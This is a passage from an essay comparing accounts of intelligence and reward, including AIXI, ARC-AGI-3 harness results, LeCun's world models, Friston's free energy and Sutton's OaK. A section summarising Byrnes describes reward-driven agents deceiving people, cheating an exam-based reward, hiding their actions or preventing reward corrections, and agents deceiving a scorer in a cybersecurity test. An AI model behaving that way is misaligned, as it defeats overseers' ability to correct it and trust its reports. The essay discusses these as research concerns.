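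Suppose an unlucky choice of language leads AIXI to assign a probability of 10/11 to getting zero reward forever if it departs from some routine. Departing is then worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09, so AIXI sticks to the routine as long as it expects more than 0.1 from it. It then never discovers that its belief was false. Leike and Hutter prove that, when the measure uses a different language from AIXI's, AIXI can score close to the minimum, while any policy a computer can run could score close to the maximum.

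AIXI is an extreme test of whether an agent can learn what it needs from reward. It has a correct reward and unlimited computing power but can still fail because it doesn't explore enough. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration can reduce the problem. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one of its hypotheses at random and acts for a while as if it were true.

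*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects to the weights as well. Almost every environment needs a program longer than 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the environments with shorter programs. Genewein and colleagues also concede that average performance over all computable worlds may not be the right measure for systems that have to be useful in ours.

AIXI can do without reward more easily than without its predictor. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the reward with a utility for whole histories, as in the first four axioms of Bowling and colleagues, and AIXI remains well defined under certain conditions. Without the predictor, AIXI could not predict which action leads to which history.

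### Learning quickly

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests, rejects a universal scale of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he points out that human intelligence is itself specialised. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Chollet therefore thinks intelligence should be defined and tested within the range of tasks that matter to people.

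Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how much the new tasks differ from those it has already seen. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after 44 million, the number AlphaZero played. They are equally skilled, but if they started with the same knowledge, the first is far more intelligent by this definition.

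Fast learners also score higher under Legg and Hutter's formula, because an agent collects little reward while it is still learning. The two accounts differ more over built-in knowledge. Legg and Hutter give an agent full credit for it, whereas Chollet considers it separately, because developers could otherwise reach any level of skill by adding enough knowledge or training data. His tests still assume the basic knowledge that people seem to be born with, about objects, other agents, small numbers and geometry.

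Reward has a smaller role in this account. Every task has a scoring function that returns a single number, and the system may get full, partial or delayed feedback about it. But Chollet explicitly leaves aside why a system should aim for a high score. He also presents his definition as useful rather than as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it.

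Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation applied the definition to interactive games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few possible actions. The instructions tell a model to win but don't explain the controls, the rules or what counts as winning, so the player has to work these out by trying things. Reaching the end of a level is the only clear sign of success. The designers rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.

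The score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each level, it is the square of

actions by a typical successful person / actions by the AI

with a cap for systems that beat the human figure. If the person needed 10 actions, an AI that took 20 would score 25% and one that took 100 would score 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, an AI that finished only the first three could score at most 6/15, or 40%.

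The designers say that people can solve every game, but this means only that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. The score also counts only actions in the game, so a model loses no points for thinking longer between moves. A system with an accurate model of a game could simulate thousands of moves, as AlphaZero does, and be scored only on the one it makes.

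At launch in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra was scoring far higher, but its score depended on its harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game and determines what the model can remember.

| Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Official, at launch | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
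| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning switched off | Provider Adapter | 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI had argued for both features in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Decoder explains that GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly in the official harness because it lost its reasoning after each action. It also reports ARC Prize's reply that a common setup without companies' own settings keeps the comparison fair.

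Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the effect of a better model with the effect of better memory. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out this mistake and acknowledges that TNW made it too. The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing the two models. But 99.9% is a reasonable estimate of what the whole system can do, because forgetting its own reasoning after every move is an odd handicap for an agent, and neither feature of the adapter is specific to these games. Astra also used about half as many tokens with the adapter on the games it solved with both harnesses.

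*ARC-AGI-3* had argued that the latest models were limited to subjects where they had both enough knowledge and exact feedback, but these results made that part of its argument outdated. Astra solved unfamiliar games and took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. It may still have had plenty of relevant practice. A developer could generate millions of similar games and reward a model for winning them, which would teach it to infer goals quickly. The designers suspect something similar happened with their earlier tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used the right colour codes for ARC puzzles without being told them.

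A defender of reward would count such training as a success because reward would have produced the ability to work out a goal, while Chollet would see it as another way to use experience to gain skill. Deciding between these views requires details of the training as well as the score. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that an RL system called StochasticGoose had already led an early preview of the test with 12.58%, so learning from reward was at least compatible with some success.

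Chollet's account would be doubtful if systems learned new tasks as efficiently as people but remained obviously unintelligent in other ways. This is hard to establish with his ARC series, because it measures the remaining gap between AI and people, and its designers plan new versions as that gap changes.

### A world model with built-in costs

AIXI gets its world model by considering every possible program. Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes an agent that learns its world model mainly by observing what happens and predicting what comes next, with no reward for doing so.

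LeCun's system converts each scene in a video into an abstract description and predicts the description of the next one. Predicting every detail would waste most of the effort on things like how each leaf on a tree will move, which nobody can foresee and which seldom matters. Training also has to keep the descriptions informative. If the system gave every scene the same description, its predictions would always be correct but would contain no information about the scenes.

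A cost module supplies the agent's goals by giving every situation a single number for how undesirable it is. Part of this cost, like hunger or pain, is built in and can't be changed by learning. Another part, the critic, learns to predict future built-in costs, much as a value function predicts return. The agent can also reweight the costs to suit the task.

A cost is a reward with a minus sign, so LeCun's agent also optimizes a single number. In much of RL, the agent has to act to find out what reward an action brings, but LeCun's agent contains its own cost function and can apply it to outcomes it has only predicted. If its model predicts that moving an arm one centimetre to the left lowers the cost from 10 to 9, and moving it to the right raises the cost to 11, the agent can choose left without first trying either move.

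*V-JEPA 2* (Assran and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, tested part of this design. The researchers trained a model on over a million hours of video, then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to teach it the effects of actions. Given a picture of the desired result, the system searched for actions whose predicted outcome was closest to it. Robot arms in two laboratories picked up and placed objects this way, without a reward and without any training in those laboratories.

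This is good evidence that an agent can learn useful knowledge of the physical world without reward. But the agent still needed something to minimize, in this case distance from the picture, and a person had to choose the picture. The method also needs a measure that changes as the agent gets closer to its goal, so it would not help with the twenty-switch lock.

Evidence could count against two of LeCun's claims. An agent that acquired broad physical skill from reward alone, with no training in prediction, would show that such a world model need not come from observation. LeCun has also argued that language models are a poor basis for planning in the physical world. Astra's success weakens that argument a little, since ARC Prize reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules. But those games use small grids that change only when the player moves, so they are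 far easier to model than a physical setting such as a kitchen.

LeCun's proposal does not solve the specification problem. The designer still has to write the built-in costs, and an agent that plans well will also be good at finding outcomes that have a low cost but are not what the designer intended.

### Preferences as expectations

The neuroscientist Karl Friston doesn't treat reward as a separate quantity. In *The free-energy principle: a unified brain theory?* (2010), he proposed that living things act to keep their surprise low. Surprise here is a measure of how improbable an observation is:

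surprise = −ln P(observation)

The probability comes from the creature's own model, which includes expectations about the states it can survive in. For example, a person's model might give a normal body temperature of about 37°C a probability of 0.9 and a temperature of 30°C a probability of 0.001. Observing the normal temperature would then have a surprise of 0.1, and observing 30°C would have a surprise of 6.9. A shivering person can reduce their surprise by putting on a coat.

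A brain usually can't calculate surprise exactly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it observes. Friston proposes that it instead minimises free energy, which is never lower than the surprise and is easier to calculate. When planning, the agent minimises the free energy it expects, so it favours actions that lead to preferred outcomes and also actions that reduce its uncertainty, such as turning on a light before looking for food.

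People often object that a creature trying to avoid surprise should stay in a dark, quiet room forever. Friston answers that real animals expect to eat, so staying in such a room soon becomes surprising. This answers the objection, but only if "expectation" covers what the animal needs as well as what it thinks will happen.

With that wider meaning, a reward becomes an expectation if the probability of each outcome is proportional to e^(reward). If food has a reward of 2 and no food a reward of 0, the agent expects food with probability 0.88 and no food with probability 0.12. The surprises are 0.13 and 2.13, which differ by exactly 2, the difference in reward. So for a single certain outcome, minimising surprise and maximising reward lead to the same choice.

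Matching preferred probabilities and maximising reward can lead to different behaviour when an agent chooses among uncertain outcomes. An agent that tries to match its preferred probabilities exactly would go without food 12% of the time, while one that maximises reward would always eat. A stronger preference almost eliminates this difference. If food had a reward of 10, the first agent would go without it less than 0.005% of the time.

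Silver and colleagues briefly considered this theory in 2021. They thought that minimising surprise might produce several natural abilities, but not an intelligence that people could direct towards many different goals. It might therefore miss abilities that particular goals demand, such as the tactics needed for checkmate. The objection is fair if what keeps an animal alive determines the expectations. If a designer may add any expectation, including "I will checkmate my opponent", the agent can pursue the corresponding goal. But choosing the expectations is then as hard for the designer as choosing a reward.

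Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, finds a similar gap in theories that define intelligence as prediction, which he argues explain a lot but not how a prediction leads to a benefit. He therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from those predictions.

Friston compares his free energy principle to the principle of least action in physics and accepts that no experiment can falsify it. Experiments can still refute specific models of how a brain implements it. If animals failed to seek useful information that such a model predicted they would seek, that would be evidence against the model. That result wouldn't show whether needs are rewards or expectations, since either description can usually be translated into the other.

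### Rewards measured in the world

Silver and Sutton returned to reward in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that AI systems that learn mainly from human data will be limited by what people already know, and that the next generation will learn mostly from the results of their own actions. These agents would keep learning over months or years rather than answering one question at a time.

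The proposal depends on what Silver and Sutton call grounded rewards. If a rater judges a cake recipe by reading it, the reward depends on the rater's opinion of what will probably happen, whereas a grounded reward depends on the result, such as how the cake tastes to somebody who eats it. Many grounded signals, such as exam marks, energy use, profit or heart rate, need no rater. Silver and Sutton think human judgement made before the result is known limits performance, because an agent can't discover a better idea if the rater doesn't recognise it.

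AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems, began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and went on to generate 100 million of its own. A proof checker, unlike a human rater, can accept a proof that no person would have thought of.

No single measurement suits every user, so the reward would adapt to the user. A user might ask for help getting fit, and a neural network would combine heart rate, sleep and steps into one number. If the user later complained of exhaustion, the network could give sleep more weight. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimising on two levels. The agent learns from many measurements, while a small amount of user feedback adjusts how they are combined.

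This partly answers the criticism by Vamplew and his co-authors. The agent still maximises a single number at any one time, but the system keeps the separate measurements and people can change the balance between them. The system could also detect delayed harms that users' approval does not reflect, provided somebody measures them.

Steven Byrnes, whose account of dopamine allowed for several learning signals, accepts that this kind of RL could produce very capable agents, which is why he is worried. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that none of the proposed rewards would make an agent care about people for their own sake. Such an agent would treat people well when that raised its reward and deceive them when deception raised it more.

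An agent rewarded for a student's Spanish exam results could earn the reward by teaching Spanish or by obtaining the exam paper. Silver and Sutton expect people to notice such problems and correct the reward before a paperclip maximiser consumes the world's resources. Byrnes replies that a capable agent would foresee the correction and, if it expected to lose reward as a result, would have a reason to hide what it was doing or prevent the change. The agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity test tried to deceive a scorer for a similar reason, although they were trained differently.

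Byrnes grants that people also learn from reward and often care about each other. He attributes this concern for others to social instincts in the brain's reward system, which nobody yet knows how to write down. If he is right, grounding a reward in measurements helps an agent discover things but doesn't solve the harder problem of what to reward.

The scientific part of Silver and Sutton's proposal is easier to test than the 2021 hypothesis. If agents trained on real results stopped improving well below the level of systems trained on human data, even after long experience, that would count against the proposal. So far, the clearest successes are in games, code and formal proofs, where an attempt takes few resources and the result arrives quickly, unlike a heart-rate trend, which takes weeks.

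### A world larger than the agent

AIXI is, in a sense, larger than its world, because it can consider every program that might describe it. In *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Khurram Javed and Sutton assume the opposite, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains other agents. No agent can then store the best action for every situation, and even a good approximation goes out of date as the agent reaches a new part of the world. A small agent that keeps learning can therefore do better than a larger one that stopped learning when training ended.

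Sutton's OaK architecture is a plan for such an agent. OaK stands for options and knowledge, where an option is a way of behaving plus a rule for when to stop. According to galtay's summary of Sutton's 2025 talk on OaK, Sutton hadn't completely worked out the idea, and he considers inadequate learning algorithms the biggest obstacle to superintelligent agents.

The agent would repeat a cycle while pursuing its ordinary reward:

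1. It learns features of its experience, such as being near a charger, and ranks them by how useful they are.
2. For each useful feature, it sets itself the subproblem of reaching a state where that feature is strong.
3. It learns an option that solves the subproblem, then a model of where the option leads and how much reward it collects on the way.
4. It plans with these models, and keeps the features that helped.

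Options let the agent plan in larger steps. A robot can treat "go to the charger" as one step instead of hundreds of wheel movements. The subproblems also count the main reward earned or lost along the way. If reaching the charger carries a bonus of 5, the robot would learn a route that loses 1 on the way, for a total of 4, rather than one that loses 8 by damaging its wheels.

Sutton therefore keeps one reward, given from outside, and expects the agent to create its other goals, so no designer has to foresee that chargers will matter. This answers Roitblat's complaint about AlphaZero more directly than any of the earlier examples did, because the agent would build its own alternatives to choose from. But it also depends more on the learning algorithm, and Sutton and several colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that standard deep networks gradually lose the ability to learn when they train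 on one new task after another. If nobody can fix this, OaK will fail at the first step, however good its reward is.

Both men have now founded companies to pursue these ideas. Silver left Google DeepMind and became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London company, in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest seed investment ever. Silver calls the system he wants to build a "superlearner", according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* (Huang and Lin), an announcement by two of the company's investors. It would discover all its knowledge, from motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, through its own experience, without pretraining.

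That plan is more radical than *Welcome to the Era of Experience* required, since AlphaProof had human proofs to start from. It is also the most direct test yet proposed of the 2021 conjecture. An agent that began with no human data and learned language, physics and social skill from reward in a rich environment would be very strong evidence for the conjecture. A failure would be harder to interpret, because Silver and colleagues never promised that the necessary experience would be practical to obtain.

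Sutton founded Oak Lab with Javed later in 2026, after both left Keen Technologies, game programmer John Carmack's AI company. TNW's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes their goal as an agent that learns continuously on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that the lab will focus on learning from experience instead of large data sets. In The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*, Sutton calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and says they need fundamentally new ideas.

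Neither company appears to have published results yet. The investment shows that some wealthy people find Silver's argument persuasive. Sutton's own assessment of current methods is a reason to expect his programme to take a while.
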